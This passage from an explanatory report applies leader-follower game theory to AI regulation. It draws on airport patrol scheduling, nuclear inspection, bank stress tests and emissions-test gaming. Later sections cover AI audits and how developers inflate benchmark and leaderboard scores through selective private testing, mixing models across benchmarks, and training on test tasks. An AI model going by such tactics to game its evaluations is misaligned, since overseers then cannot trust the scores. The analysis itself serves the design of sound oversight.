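Suppose each regulator reduces the developer's fine by t for every unit of effort on its own concern, and that each kind of effort makes the other more expensive. Let a be the effort on privacy and f the effort on fairness, with a total cost of

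a²/2 + f²/2 + af/2

If the privacy regulator raises its t by 1, the developer increases its privacy effort by 1.33 and cuts its fairness effort by 0.67. Each regulator ignores the harm it does to the other's goal, because that goal is not its job.

If each regulator's payoff is the effort on its own concern minus an enforcement cost of t²/2, each will set t at 1.33. The developer then puts an effort of 0.89 into each concern, but each regulator's enforcement cost is also 0.89, so each has a payoff of 0. If the regulators chose their rates together, they would set t at 0.67. Effort would fall to 0.44 for each concern, but each regulator's payoff would rise to 0.22. Much like the generalist and the specialist, each regulator ignores an effect it has on the other, and both would gain from a binding agreement.

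Separate regulators are not always too strict. If privacy work made fairness work cheaper, each regulator would set its rate too low. And if enforcement cost very little, the extra effort from setting rates separately might be desirable.

Two limits can also be impossible to meet together, even if each is reasonable alone. According to Bornstein and colleagues, Yaghini's game handles trade-offs by searching for an equilibrium on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where no goal can improve without worsening another. The search must estimate this frontier and takes several rounds, in which the regulators help adjust the developer's strategy. Bornstein and colleagues object that helping developers find their best strategy is not a regulator's job, and they prefer a one-round auction with one regulator.

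However, their auction needs a single score, so a regulator that cares about several things has to combine them by giving each a weight. Those weights determine how much unfairness is acceptable in return for more privacy, which is what the two regulators disagreed about.

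## Use of leader-follower models outside AI

Leader-follower models have a longer record in other fields, but the cases provide different kinds of evidence. Police at Los Angeles airport used a Stackelberg model to set their patrol schedules. Researchers on arms control and banking used such models to analyse policies that officials had chosen by other means. Nobody solved a game before setting the rules on car emissions and air quality, but companies and cities reacted to those rules much as followers would.

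### Patrols at Los Angeles airport

Before 2007, the Los Angeles airport police ran one road checkpoint a day. They kept it in the same place all day and moved it from day to day through a fixed, repeating sequence of roads. Anyone who watched long enough could predict the next location. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes ARMOR, the program that replaced this routine. The police began using it for checkpoints in August 2007 and for dog patrols in the terminals that November.

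In the model, the police are the leader and choose where to place the available checkpoints on the inbound roads. The follower is an attacker who has watched the checkpoints and chooses a road or decides not to attack. The payoffs depend on how much damage an attack by that road could do, the type of attacker, and the chance that a checkpoint catches the attacker, which falls as traffic gets heavier. The game isn't zero-sum, because even an attacker who is caught may gain publicity.

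An officer enters the number of checkpoints and the hours to cover. ARMOR then builds the payoff tables, computes the best mixed strategy and draws a schedule from it. In an example with two checkpoints and three roads, where A and B matter much more than C, the program might choose A and B with probability 0.7, A and C with 0.15, and B and C with 0.15. Roads A and B would then each have a checkpoint 85 percent of the time and C 30 percent of the time, so an attacker would risk meeting a checkpoint on any of the three roads.

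The number of attacker types, such as smugglers and well-funded terrorists, made the games hard to solve. The police wanted at least four types. In the largest game, for the dog patrols, the police had 784 possible actions and each type of attacker had eight, one for each terminal. The older method solves one linear programme for each combination of attacker responses, so four types require up to 8⁴ = 4,096 programmes. In tests on one week of patrols, it could not finish within 20 minutes for more than two types. ARMOR's algorithm handles the types separately within a single optimisation and solved the game with four types within 80 seconds.

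The police can force or forbid a checkpoint, for example after a tip-off. Frequent changes would destroy the calculated probabilities, so the program warns the police when a change conflicts strongly with its solution. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) reports that officers had not in practice chosen to alter the schedules. They did object to the first dog patrol schedules, which planned their movements in too much detail, and preferred a looser version.

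### How well the patrols worked

Pita and colleagues compared ARMOR's schedules with ones that give every terminal the same chance of a patrol. On one Friday, six dog teams with equal chances gave the police an expected payoff of −1.47, while three teams on ARMOR's schedule gave 1.37. The comparison uses the same payoffs from which ARMOR computed its schedule, and these came from interviews with security experts. With equal resources, an optimal schedule cannot do worse than any other under the payoffs used to compute it, so the result shows how much the weighting improves the expected payoff if those payoffs are right.

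The schedules were not very sensitive to some of these estimates. When the researchers quadrupled the police's losses from successful attacks, the best strategy stayed the same with one or three checkpoints and changed slightly with two. This fits the result from security games that the best coverage often depends on what the attacker gains rather than what the defender loses. The test doesn't show what would happen if the experts had misjudged the attackers' gains, and Taylor and colleagues warn that errors in payoffs can change the best schedule arbitrarily. The expected payoff from dog patrols was similar whether attackers who were indifferent between targets chose the best one for the police, the worst or one at random.

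The researchers also tested the schedules on people, who were paid according to how well they did in a game about stealing treasure from pirates. Some players knew the pirates' strategy exactly, and others had not observed it at all. ARMOR's strategy did better than a strategy of equal chances in every condition. This is better evidence than the calculation because the players were free to act irrationally, but paid volunteers may not behave like terrorists.

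Evidence from the airport is limited. In January 2009, police found firearms in seven stops at ARMOR's checkpoints, in one case 16 handguns and several other weapons. The checkpoints had inspected more than 285,000 vehicles by then. But arrest statistics were confidential, so nobody outside the police could tell whether the old routine would have found fewer weapons. Taylor and colleagues thought that switching the program on and off to compare results would have been impractical at best and unethical at worst. Comparing the years before and after would also have been flawed, because around the same time a larger budget allowed the police to run several checkpoints a day instead of one.

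Much of any improvement may also have come simply from randomising. The old sequence was predictable, and choosing roads at random would have fixed that without a model. The model adds the best probability for each road, and the only evidence on whether this helps comes from the calculations and the laboratory games.

### Air marshals and the Coast Guard

The US Federal Air Marshal Service, which puts armed officers on passenger flights, faces the same problem on a larger scale. There are about 17 trillion ways to assign ten officers to 100 flights, so a program cannot list them all as it can for checkpoints. *IRIS* (Tsai, Rathi and colleagues, 2009) adapted the approach for the service, which began limited use of the resulting system on international flights in October 2009. As in other security games, the program can work with one coverage probability per target, which here means 100 numbers.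 It must also ensure that officers can fly the resulting schedule, including their return flights.

Nobody knows how many attacks air marshals deter. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies, reported in *Aviation Security* (2017) that the Transportation Security Administration had data on how well baggage screening and explosives-detection dogs worked, but none for the air marshals. It recommended looking for ways to measure deterrence, with the marshals as the top priority. GAO (2016) had already recommended that the marshal service carry out and document a risk assessment to guide its choice of domestic flights, and the service later did so. A scheduling program needs such an assessment because the value of each target is one of its inputs.

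The Coast Guard's version, PROTECT, schedules patrol boats in ports and began in Boston in 2011. Its designers replaced the assumption that the attacker always picks the best target with a "quantal response" model, in which the attacker chooses better targets more often but sometimes makes mistakes. If one target is worth 1 to the attacker and another is worth 0, a perfectly rational attacker always chooses the first. Under a typical quantal response formula, the attacker might choose it 73 percent of the time. A patrol planned for such an attacker has to keep some protection on targets that a perfectly rational attacker would ignore, and it depends less on exact ties between targets. The Coast Guard also had a team play the attackers and assess the patrols, a check that Taylor and colleagues had considered useful but costly for the airport.

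### How firm the savings are

Kim and colleagues write that security games have saved the US government more than $100 million. One of them, Milind Tambe, helped to develop ARMOR. They cite two benefit-cost studies by analysts linked to CREATE, a research centre at the University of Southern California. Von Winterfeldt, Rose and colleagues (2022), in *Centers of Excellence Landscape III*, summarise the centre's estimates, in 2017 dollars:

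| Program | Cost | Median net benefit | Benefit per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARMOR (airport police) | $1.1 million | $29 million | $28 |
| IRIS (air marshals) | $1.8 million | $530 million | $304 |
| PROTECT (Coast Guard) | $0.7 million | $36 million | $51 |

The total is nearly $600 million, well above Kim and colleagues' figure, but almost nine tenths of it comes from the air marshal program. GAO found that nobody had measured that program's effect on security.

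Farrow and von Winterfeldt (2020), in *Retrospective Benefit–Cost Analysis of Security-Enhancing and Cost-Saving Technologies*, assume rationality in order to value a relative increase in security without knowing its absolute level. Roughly, an agency that spends $100 million a year on patrols must think they are worth at least that much. If a better schedule makes the same patrols 5 percent more effective, the improvement is worth about $5 million a year, however many attacks the patrols prevent. This estimate is too high if the agency was spending too much to begin with. And if the 5 percent figure comes from the game model, the savings are a prediction of the model and cannot count as evidence for it.

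Farrow and von Winterfeldt acknowledge large uncertainty about how much the programs reduced risk and test how far the results depend on it. Von Winterfeldt and colleagues describe such studies as order-of-magnitude estimates, which reviewers received favourably. They also report that benefits exceeded costs in all 25 projects selected for analysis, so it is hard to know what the method would show for a failed project. CREATE lists ARMOR and its successors among its achievements, and the Department of Homeland Security funded both the research and the evaluation. For PROTECT, the estimated benefit is lower vulnerability to attack, which may be valuable but is not money the government has saved.

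Taylor and colleagues count it as a success for the airport if a deterred attacker strikes elsewhere. That is reasonable for an airport police force, but a national government would count only the difference in harm between the two targets.

The police could use the leader-follower model to schedule patrols because they could list every road and terminal, and because attackers could watch the same patrols day after day, as the model assumes. But nobody had an independent measure of how many attacks the schedules prevented, so the strongest claims about their benefits still depend on the model.

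### Inspecting for secret nuclear tests

In the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. Instruments could detect a tremor from far away but could not always tell an earthquake from an underground explosion, so the treaty would need on-site inspections. By 1963, the Americans wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviets offered two or three. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

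Game theorists asked how an inspector should use a small number of visits. In Michael Maschler's 1966 paper, *A Price Leadership Method for Solving the Inspector's Non-Constant-Sum Game*, the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it. The game is non-constant-sum because the inspector and the inspected country both lose if a violation is discovered and the treaty collapses.

Suppose there will be two tremors and the inspector has one visit. The country wants to carry out one test, which it can disguise as either tremor. Its payoff is 1 for an undetected test, -1 for a detected test, and 0 for obeying the treaty. If the inspector uses the visit on the first tremor, the country can test safely at the second. If the inspector saves the visit, he is certain to use it on the second tremor, so the country won't test then.

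Let p be the probability that the inspector visits the first tremor. Testing at the first tremor gives the country an expected payoff of

(1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

and waiting gives it p, because waiting pays only if the visit has already been used. The two are equal at p = 1/3. An inspector who commits to this probability, with ties broken in its favour, faces no test while the visit remains. The country tests only when the visit has gone to the first tremor, which happens a third of the time.

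If the inspector loses 1 from an undetected test and 0.5 from a detected one, its expected loss when it commits to an announced strategy is 1/3. Without commitment, it would still visit the first tremor a third of the time, but the country would test during that tremor with probability 2/3, and the inspector's expected loss would be 2/3. Announcing the strategy therefore halves the loss with no extra visits. Some loss remains because one visit cannot cover two tremors.

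The survey of inspection games by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir also covers nuclear material that a country might divert from civilian plants to weapons. An inspector compares the amount of material that should be in a plant with the amount measured. The two never match exactly, so the inspector must decide how large a gap justifies an alarm, knowing that the operator may hide a theft within the normal measurement error. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out these inspections, treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms a year and the measurements have an error of 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs. When the error is that large, a better inspection strategy helps only so much, and more accurate measurement may help more.

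These models analysed inspection, but governments negotiated its terms. Where the models fit well, the inspector has something to count or weigh, such as tremors, declared plants or kilograms of plutonium. The models offer little protection against undeclared sites. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had pursued a large weapons programme outside its declared sites, and the International Atomic Energy Agency then sought wider powers to look for undeclared activity.

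### Whether to show banks the stress test

Each year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, uses its own models to estimate how much each large bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. The larger the estimated loss, the more capital the bank must hold. The Federal Reserve has long published the recession scenario but kept important details of the models secret, because a bank that knew them could take on more of the risks that the models measure badly. In a summary of their research for Duke University (2020), the economists Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams quote Daniel Tarullo, a former governor of the Federal Reserve, who warned in 2016 that "full disclosure would permit firms to game the system".

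Banks replied that secrecy also had drawbacks, since they could prepare as well as possible and still fail a stress test unexpectedly. Leitner and Williams take this complaint seriously, partly because other research has found that banks lend less when they are unsure about regulation. In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2023), they ask when a regulator should reveal its model.

A small example with invented numbers shows both dangers. Suppose a bank can go into one of ten kinds of lending. Eight are sound and two are dangerous, and the bank knows which. The regulator's model passes only six of the sound kinds, but also one of the dangerous ones. A bank that passes earns 2 from sound lending or 4 from dangerous lending. A bank that fails loses 10. Society gains 3 from each bank that passes with sound loans, loses 5 from each that passes with dangerous ones, and gets nothing from banks that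 fail or do not lend.

If the model is secret, a bank that chooses a sound kind of loan has a 75 percent chance of passing, for an expected payoff of

0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 10 = −1

Dangerous lending has an expected payoff of −3. The bank therefore makes neither kind of loan, which means secrecy has stopped the useful lending as well as the gaming.

If the regulator publishes the model, a prudent bank picks one of the six sound kinds that pass, while a bank that cares only about profit picks the dangerous kind that passes. Publishing makes society better off as long as fewer than three in eight banks care only about profit.

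The regulator could instead keep the model secret and make the test easier. Suppose the easier test passes seven of the eight sound kinds but also both dangerous ones. Sound lending now has an expected payoff of 0.5, so prudent banks start lending, but the gamers can make dangerous loans with no risk of failing. In this example, society is worse off than if the regulator had published the original test, because some prudent banks still fail and the gamers lose nothing.

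Leitner and Williams reach a similar conclusion in a much more general model. An easier test can solve the problem of too little lending, but some disclosure may still be best, for instance if banks have a large appetite for risk or if a shortage of capital does little harm. The regulator can also disclose only part of its model. Among the simpler partial rules they consider, a cutoff works best, under which banks learn roughly on which side of a line the regulator's model falls.

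Their 2017 working paper adds that when the regulator can choose the pass mark, complete secrecy is a mistake if the regulator is uncertain enough about the banks, because it then cannot tell how easy to make the test. This conflicts with a simple reading of Tarullo's warning but does not refute him, since disclosure causes gaming in their model too. Whether disclosure is worthwhile depends on quantities that a regulator may find hard to estimate.

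The dispute over disclosure has also been legal. In 2016 the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation argued that the Federal Reserve's stress-test procedures broke the law on how US agencies make rules, and asked for more openness. *Transparent stress tests?*, a post on the economics blog Money and Banking, answered that the proposed changes would make the tests much less effective and another crisis more likely. In 2019 the Federal Reserve took a middle course and began to publish more about its models, including the losses they predict for hypothetical sets of loans. Banking groups sued the Federal Reserve in December 2024.

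In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed going much further by publishing its stress-test models and scenarios for comment before using them. It would do the same for major changes in later years. Supporters expected better models and fewer unpleasant surprises for banks. Michael Barr, a governor who voted against the proposals, objected that they would weaken the test and make it easier to game. Consultation also takes time, so the regulator may be slow to correct a weakness that banks have already found.

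The test recurs every year, so the regulator's model is harder to keep secret than it would be in a one-round game. A bank knows its own loans and sees its own result, so it can learn something about the model from each test. The regulator learns much less about whether its model is right, because only a severe recession would show that, and banks must already have the capital when one hits.

### Cars that did better in the laboratory

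In 2009, the European Union adopted a limit on carbon dioxide emissions from new cars. By 2015, each manufacturer's cars had to meet a target based on an average of 130 grams per kilometre, with a fine for every gram above it. The emissions figures came from a laboratory test that manufacturers knew in detail. Manufacturers could lower their figures by fitting more efficient engines, or by preparing the test car to use less fuel than a customer's car, for instance by choosing special tyres and exploiting the tolerances in the procedure.

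Official emissions fell from about 170 grams in 2001 to about 120 in 2015. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, compared the official figures with fuel use on the road and found that real emissions were about 9 percent higher in 2001 and 42 percent higher in 2015. Real emissions therefore fell only from about 185 grams to about 170. In terms of m = s + λg, the score improved by 50 grams, of which 15 were real. Some of the other 35 may not have been deliberate. For example, the test left out air conditioning, which became more common.

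Mathias Reynaert and James Sallee, in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (2021), used Dutch drivers' fuel purchase records to study this gap, and found that gaming rose sharply. They conclude from simulations that buyers on the whole gained from the gaming, even when they believed the label and their cars used more fuel than it said.

Buyers can gain when a manufacturer games an emissions test, because the car is cheaper. Suppose a real improvement would add €600 to the price and save the buyer €400 in fuel. If the manufacturer games the test instead and passes on the lower cost, the buyer is €200 better off. The false label may also lead the buyer to choose the wrong car, but the buyer still comes out ahead unless that mistake costs more than €200. Buyers who gain have little reason to complain, and the loss falls on the people the extra emissions harm, whom the rule was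 meant to protect.

Volkswagen went further with other pollutants. In 2015 it admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars had software that could recognise a test and turn up the emission controls.

The European case shows followers responding to a published metric as the theory predicts. It doesn't show that a Stackelberg model would have produced a better test, because no regulator had used one to set the test. Researchers could detect the response because fuel purchases gave them a measure that manufacturers had not prepared for. The EU introduced a more realistic laboratory test in 2017 and has since required new cars to record their actual fuel use. For petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021, the European Commission found a gap of about 20 percent between official and actual fuel use. The gap is still large, but regulators no longer have to rely on outside researchers to find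 it.

### Air monitors with a published timetable

Many US air monitors used to measure particle pollution only once every six days, and the Environmental Protection Agency published the dates in advance. A county whose readings were too high could face costly restrictions, so local governments and factories knew which days' pollution would count against them.

The timetable made it cheap to improve the score. A city that cuts pollution by one unit every day lowers both its true average and its measured average by one unit. If it makes the cut only on the 61 or so days a year when the monitor runs, the measured average still falls by one unit, at about a sixth of the cost, but the true average falls by only a sixth of a unit.

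*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite images to compare pollution on monitored and unmonitored days. A monitor on a six-day cycle runs once on each day of the week over 42 days, so weekday traffic cannot explain a difference. Pollution was about 1.6 percent lower on monitored days. The difference was larger when a city was at high risk of breaking the limit, which is when it had most to gain. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, so local governments probably contributed to the difference.

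A difference of 1.6 percent is small relative to the incentive. Most sources of pollution, such as traffic and heating, are hard to switch off for one day in six, and many of the people responsible had no reason to care about the readings. A model in which a single follower controls all the pollution and responds perfectly would have predicted much more gaming than Zou found.

The agency could have fixed this without taking more measurements by keeping the dates secret. Each day would then have had a one in six chance of counting, so a city would have had to cut pollution every day to lower its expected reading by one unit. By publishing the dates, the agency made the same mistake as an inspector who picks the year's inspection dates at random and then announces them. The satellites revealed the difference because they also passed over on the other five days.

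## Whether the assumptions hold for AI regulation

The Los Angeles airport police controlled their own patrols, and anybody could watch the checkpoints. A regulator of AI companies depends on legislators for its powers, so it may be unable to commit as firmly as the leader in a Stackelberg model. It also depends on the companies for much of its information, so it may be unable to predict their responses as well as the model assumes.

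### How firmly regulators can commit

Without commitment, the inspection game becomes simultaneous, and the regulator loses 1 instead of 0.2. Most real regulators fall between full commitment and none, because developers think it likely but not certain that the regulator will do what it has announced.

Let p be the announced inspection rate and c the probability the developer assigns to the regulator carrying out its announced inspections at all. A developer that gains 1 from an uninspected violation and loses 4 from an inspected one complies only if c × p is at least 0.2. If c is 0.5, the regulator has to announce a rate of 0.4, and following through costs it twice as much as the rate of 0.2 that is enough when c is 1. If c is below 0.2, even a promise to inspect everyone does not deter violations.

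Legal powers can raise c. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It can evaluate models itself and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission may choose not to use these powers, so the Act does not fix an inspection probability. Illinois will require audits from 2028. An audit requirement makes the audit certain but leaves open what auditors test and what result is good enough. The AI Act also requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them using up-to-date methods, but it sets no pass mark. These laws commit regulators to evaluation in general more than to a particular evaluation policy with a known p or τ.

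Some of this flexibility is useful. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that audit conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks because AI systems keep changing. It proposes that conclusions should lapse automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold, and that a new release or a serious incident should trigger a fresh review. A regulator could commit to such a procedure instead of a fixed test.

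Postponing a rule has the opposite effect on c. The EU has postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for these systems as a case where benchmarks help decide what may enter the market.

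Postponing a rule makes the next deadline less credible, even when there is a good reason for it, such as companies lacking the technical standards they need. Suppose preparing for a rule costs a developer 10, and being unprepared when it takes effect costs 30. Preparing is worthwhile if the developer thinks the rule has more than a one in three chance of arriving on time, so a developer that puts the chance at 60 percent will prepare. If the rule is then postponed and the developer thinks the new date has only a 30 percent chance of being met, it will wait.

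Under voluntary agreements, the regulator commits to very little. In September 2026, six US technology companies signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls and external auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Customers and investors may punish a company that breaks such a promise, but the accord does not require a regulator to inspect anyone or impose a penalty.

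### What developers can see of the policy

A developer can respond to a policy only if it knows what the policy is. In the game of strict and lenient grading, committing to strict grading raised the regulator's payoff from 1 to 2 because the developer saw the commitment and invested in safety. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) found that a leader loses this kind of advantage when the follower's information is even slightly unreliable.

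Suppose the developer receives a report on the grading that is right 99 percent of the time. If the developer is certain that the regulator grades strictly, it will treat a report of lenient grading as a rare error and invest anyway. But then the regulator would do better by grading leniently, which would give it 3 instead of 2. The developer can foresee this, so it can't be certain of strict grading. The only equilibrium in which neither side randomizes is lenient grading and no investment, which gives the regulator 1, the same as it would get if it couldn't commit.

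Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this result depends on leaving out mixed strategies. The game also has an equilibrium in which the regulator grades strictly 99 percent of the time. The developer always invests after a report of strict grading. After a report of lenient grading, it considers the regulator equally likely to be strict or lenient, so it is indifferent between investing and not investing. It invests 49 percent of the time in that case, which makes the regulator indifferent between strict and lenient grading. The regulator's average payoff is 1.99. If the reports are right only 90 percent of the time, the corresponding equilibrium still gives it about 1.88.

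The existence of a good equilibrium doesn't show that players will reach it, because another mixed equilibrium lies close to the one without commitment. Van Damme and Hurkens support the good equilibrium with a theory of how rational players choose between equilibria. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, studied the question in an experiment with students in Berlin, using a game with the same incentives as the grading game.

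With signals that were 99 percent reliable, 13 of 20 leaders chose the equivalent of strict grading in the first round, and 19 did so in the fifth. With 90 percent reliability, the number rose from 7 to 14. In a separate ten-round session with the same reliability, it rose from 3 of 11 leaders to 9. Followers mostly trusted the signal. Across all the noisy sessions, they received the signal for the strict choice 212 times and acted as though the leader had been lenient in only 16 of those cases, whereas in Bagwell's equilibrium they would do so every time. A company studying a regulation faces a much harder problem than these students did, but the experiment suggests that small misunderstandings need not destroy the value of commitment.

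A similar problem arises when the follower has to spend money or effort to find out what the leader has done. *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013) shows that in many standard games, commitment loses its value even if the amount required is small. A developer that feels sure of the policy won't spend anything to check it, so the regulator can change it without losing the developer's cooperation. Commitment regains its value if players sometimes make mistakes.

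*Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extends the more hopeful result to games with many players. It shows that if there are no exact coincidences in the payoffs, at least one outcome of the perfectly observed game survives when observation is slightly noisy. *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment* (Bhaskar, 2009) finds an exception in which the leader has to buy an essential input from a supplier that sets the price. A regulator that relies on a private laboratory for testing could be in a similar position.

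AI companies can easily read the text of a rule, but they may not know how thoroughly officials apply it. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) studies games in which the follower can observe only some aspects of the leader's actions. Suppose developers in the inspection game can count audits but cannot judge their quality. A thorough audit costs the regulator 1 and catches any violation, while a superficial one costs 0.2 and catches nothing.

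If developers expected thorough audits and all complied, the regulator could save 0.8 per audit by auditing superficially. Because it loses 10 from each missed violation, it has a reason to be thorough only if at least 8 percent of developers violate the rule. Its best option is to audit 20 percent of developers and accept violations by 8 percent. It then loses 0.2 on audits and 0.64 on missed violations, for a total of 0.84. Its loss was 1 with no commitment and 0.2 with full commitment, so committing only to the number of audits secures a fifth of the possible benefit.

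A regulator can reduce this problem by making the quality of audits visible. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, so that outsiders would know how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them. At the highest level, they could rule out any significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues think the top two levels are not yet feasible.

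A developer also needs many observations to estimate the probability of inspection. If a regulator inspects each release with a probability of 20 percent, a developer has an 11 percent chance of making ten releases without an inspection. Such a developer could easily conclude that the regulator never inspects anyone. Publishing the number of inspections across the industry would give every developer a larger sample.

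### Unknown payoffs and imperfect responses

To set the right inspection rate, the regulator has to know what a violation is worth to the developer. If the developer gains G from an uninspected violation and pays a fine F for an inspected one, it complies when the inspection rate p is at least G / (G + F). Under the AI Act, the highest fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million. To deter that company, the regulator has to inspect 33 percent of the time if a violation is worth €300 million to it, and 77 percent of the time if a violation is worth €2 billion.

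How much a company gains from a violation depends on its plans and its competitors, which the regulator cannot observe well. The Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the market, and the company's loss from this is just as hard to estimate. A cautious regulator could plan for the highest plausible gain, but it would then inspect more than twice as often as the lower estimate requires. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games and Extension to Limited Lookahead* (Kroer, Farina and Sandholm) develops robust policies of this kind for games with several stages, including games where the follower plans only a few steps ahead.

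Developers may also respond imperfectly to a policy they know. *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2010) allows for two kinds of error. The follower may choose an action that is only close to the best. It may also have seen too little of the leader's behaviour, so its estimates lean towards equal probabilities for each of the leader's actions, a bias known as anchoring.

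Anchoring changes the best policy in the earlier example with one review team and two hazard areas. When a developer neglects one area at a time, the team should review area A two thirds of the time and area B one third. A developer whose estimates lie halfway between these rates and equal coverage will believe the rates are 58 and 42 percent, so it will neglect A. The regulator can exploit this by raising the coverage of A to just under five in six, because the developer will still prefer to neglect A and the team will catch it more often. But a developer that knows the true rates would switch to B and gain about 0.67, twice what it could gain under the original policy.

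Pita and colleagues tested six methods on 218 people, who played 2,960 games based on security at Los Angeles airport. The method that allowed for both errors earned the leader significantly more than the existing methods. The standard method, which the airport was using, sometimes did worse than simple rules such as giving every action the same probability, although it had beaten equal probabilities in every condition of the earlier treasure game.

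A large company has lawyers and engineers to work out its best response, so it may make fewer such errors than a volunteer in an experiment. But its departments may have different goals, and the people who choose the training data may never read the regulation. US cities, too, responded only weakly to the published timetable for air monitors.

### Who moves first

In the models, the regulator announces a test and the developer responds, but AI companies often develop or choose the tests themselves. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that rely on non-public information. They recommend that auditors define the metrics and criteria instead of checking results by methods the company has selected.

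A developer may even pay for the test. Branford and Kraft recount that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, and then used it to advertise its o3 model. OpenAI and the benchmark's creator, Epoch AI, had agreed to keep the partnership secret until the model's release. They had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems.

Zhang and colleagues treat the choice of leader as a policy decision. They would let companies lead in ordinary civil uses, such as product recommendations, where mistakes do little harm and regulators cannot foresee how the technology will develop. Regulators would lead in medicine, finance, self-driving cars and military uses, because companies do not bear all the harm from a failure there. Regulators would also lead whenever a system's capability exceeded a set threshold. Combining the two criteria, use and capability,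 gives four cases, which they mention but do not analyze.

If the developer moves first, the regulator can lose the whole benefit of commitment. In the grading game, the regulator does best to grade leniently whatever the developer has done, so a developer that moves first does not invest, and each side gets 1. The developer is no better off than when the regulator leads, and the regulator loses the extra 1 it gained by committing to strict grading.

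*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) argues that the order of moves depends on how quickly each side adjusts. The slower side leads, because the faster one has time to settle on its best response before the slower one moves again. In the paper's example, a company retrains its spam filter every few hours, while spammers change their emails once a week. A spammer gains little from emails designed to beat the current filter, because the company will replace it long before the week is over. The spammer is therefore the leader, and has to choose emails that will still get through after the filter has adapted.

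Zrnic and colleagues also describe ride-hailing drivers who logged off together to create an apparent shortage and logged back on after the pricing algorithm raised fares in response. The drivers were the leaders, even though the company had written the algorithm before they acted.

A regulator that works through legislation is usually slower than an AI company, so it leads. But one that replaces its test every month may be faster than a developer that spends half a year training a model, so the developer has to plan its training around how the test will change. Frequent updates limit the damage from leaked test items, but they may make the regulator the follower.

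It need not be bad for the regulator if the developer leads. Zrnic and colleagues study a standard setting in which a decision-maker classifies agents using logistic regression, a common statistical method, and the agents can change the features the decision-maker sees but not their true category. They show that both sides prefer the agents to lead in this setting.

The model with a reward per point gives a simple example of such a shared interest. Suppose the regulator will adopt whichever of two tests a developer makes standard. The developer cannot game one test (λ = 0) but can game the other (λ = 1), and a unit of safety is worth 1 to the regulator. If the reward is fixed at 1 per point, the developer earns 0.5 under the test it cannot game and 1 under the other, so it chooses the one it can game. But if the regulator will set the best reward for whichever test it gets, the developer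 earns 0.5 and 0.25 respectively, so it prefers the test it cannot game, as the regulator does.

This example has only one developer, and Zrnic and colleagues likewise treat the agents' actions as a single total. But a small company among many has little effect on the regulator's next test or reward, so it has less reason to hold back from gaming. The results of Zrnic and colleagues also require one side to adjust much faster than the other.

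### How developers respond to rankings

Much of the evidence that AI developers respond to metrics comes from public rankings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that some companies privately tested many variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, which ranks AI systems by users' votes, before publishing the best result. Selecting the best result can inflate a score even if all the variants are equally good. If ten variants have the same true score and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest result will be about 15 points too high on average.

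Branford and Kraft report a similar practice with Meta's Llama 4 models, released in 2025. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said in an interview that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Each score came from a real model, but customers could not get all of the reported results from any one model.

Developers can also prepare for a test without seeing its items, by training on similar tasks. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* cites 2025 research by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who call this "training on the test task". This may teach a system something useful, but it also makes a developer that does it look better than an equally good one that does not.

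*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* examines how many of a benchmark's datasets a developer would have to train on to put its model at the top. The number depends on how the ranking combines results. Suppose a model scores 70 on each of five datasets, its only rival scores 80 on each, and training on a dataset raises the model's score there to 100. If the ranking uses average scores, training on two datasets is enough, because the model's average rises to 82. If the ranking uses the share of comparisons each model wins, the developer has to train on three.

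The table gives the median number of datasets across all the models in two real collections.

| Collection | Models | Datasets | Needed with average scores | Needed with share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge questions in many subjects) | 22 | 57 | 16 | 44.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) | 4,507 | 24 | 13 | 22 |

Counting wins is safer because a very high score on one dataset cannot make up for losing on the others. Finding the cheapest set of datasets to train on is also NP-hard under this rule, but that offers limited protection because a particular ranking may still be easy to manipulate. The calculation assumes that training on a dataset always puts the model first on that dataset and changes nothing else. It measures how vulnerable a ranking is, not how many developers have exploited it.

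### Whether the same happens to safety scores

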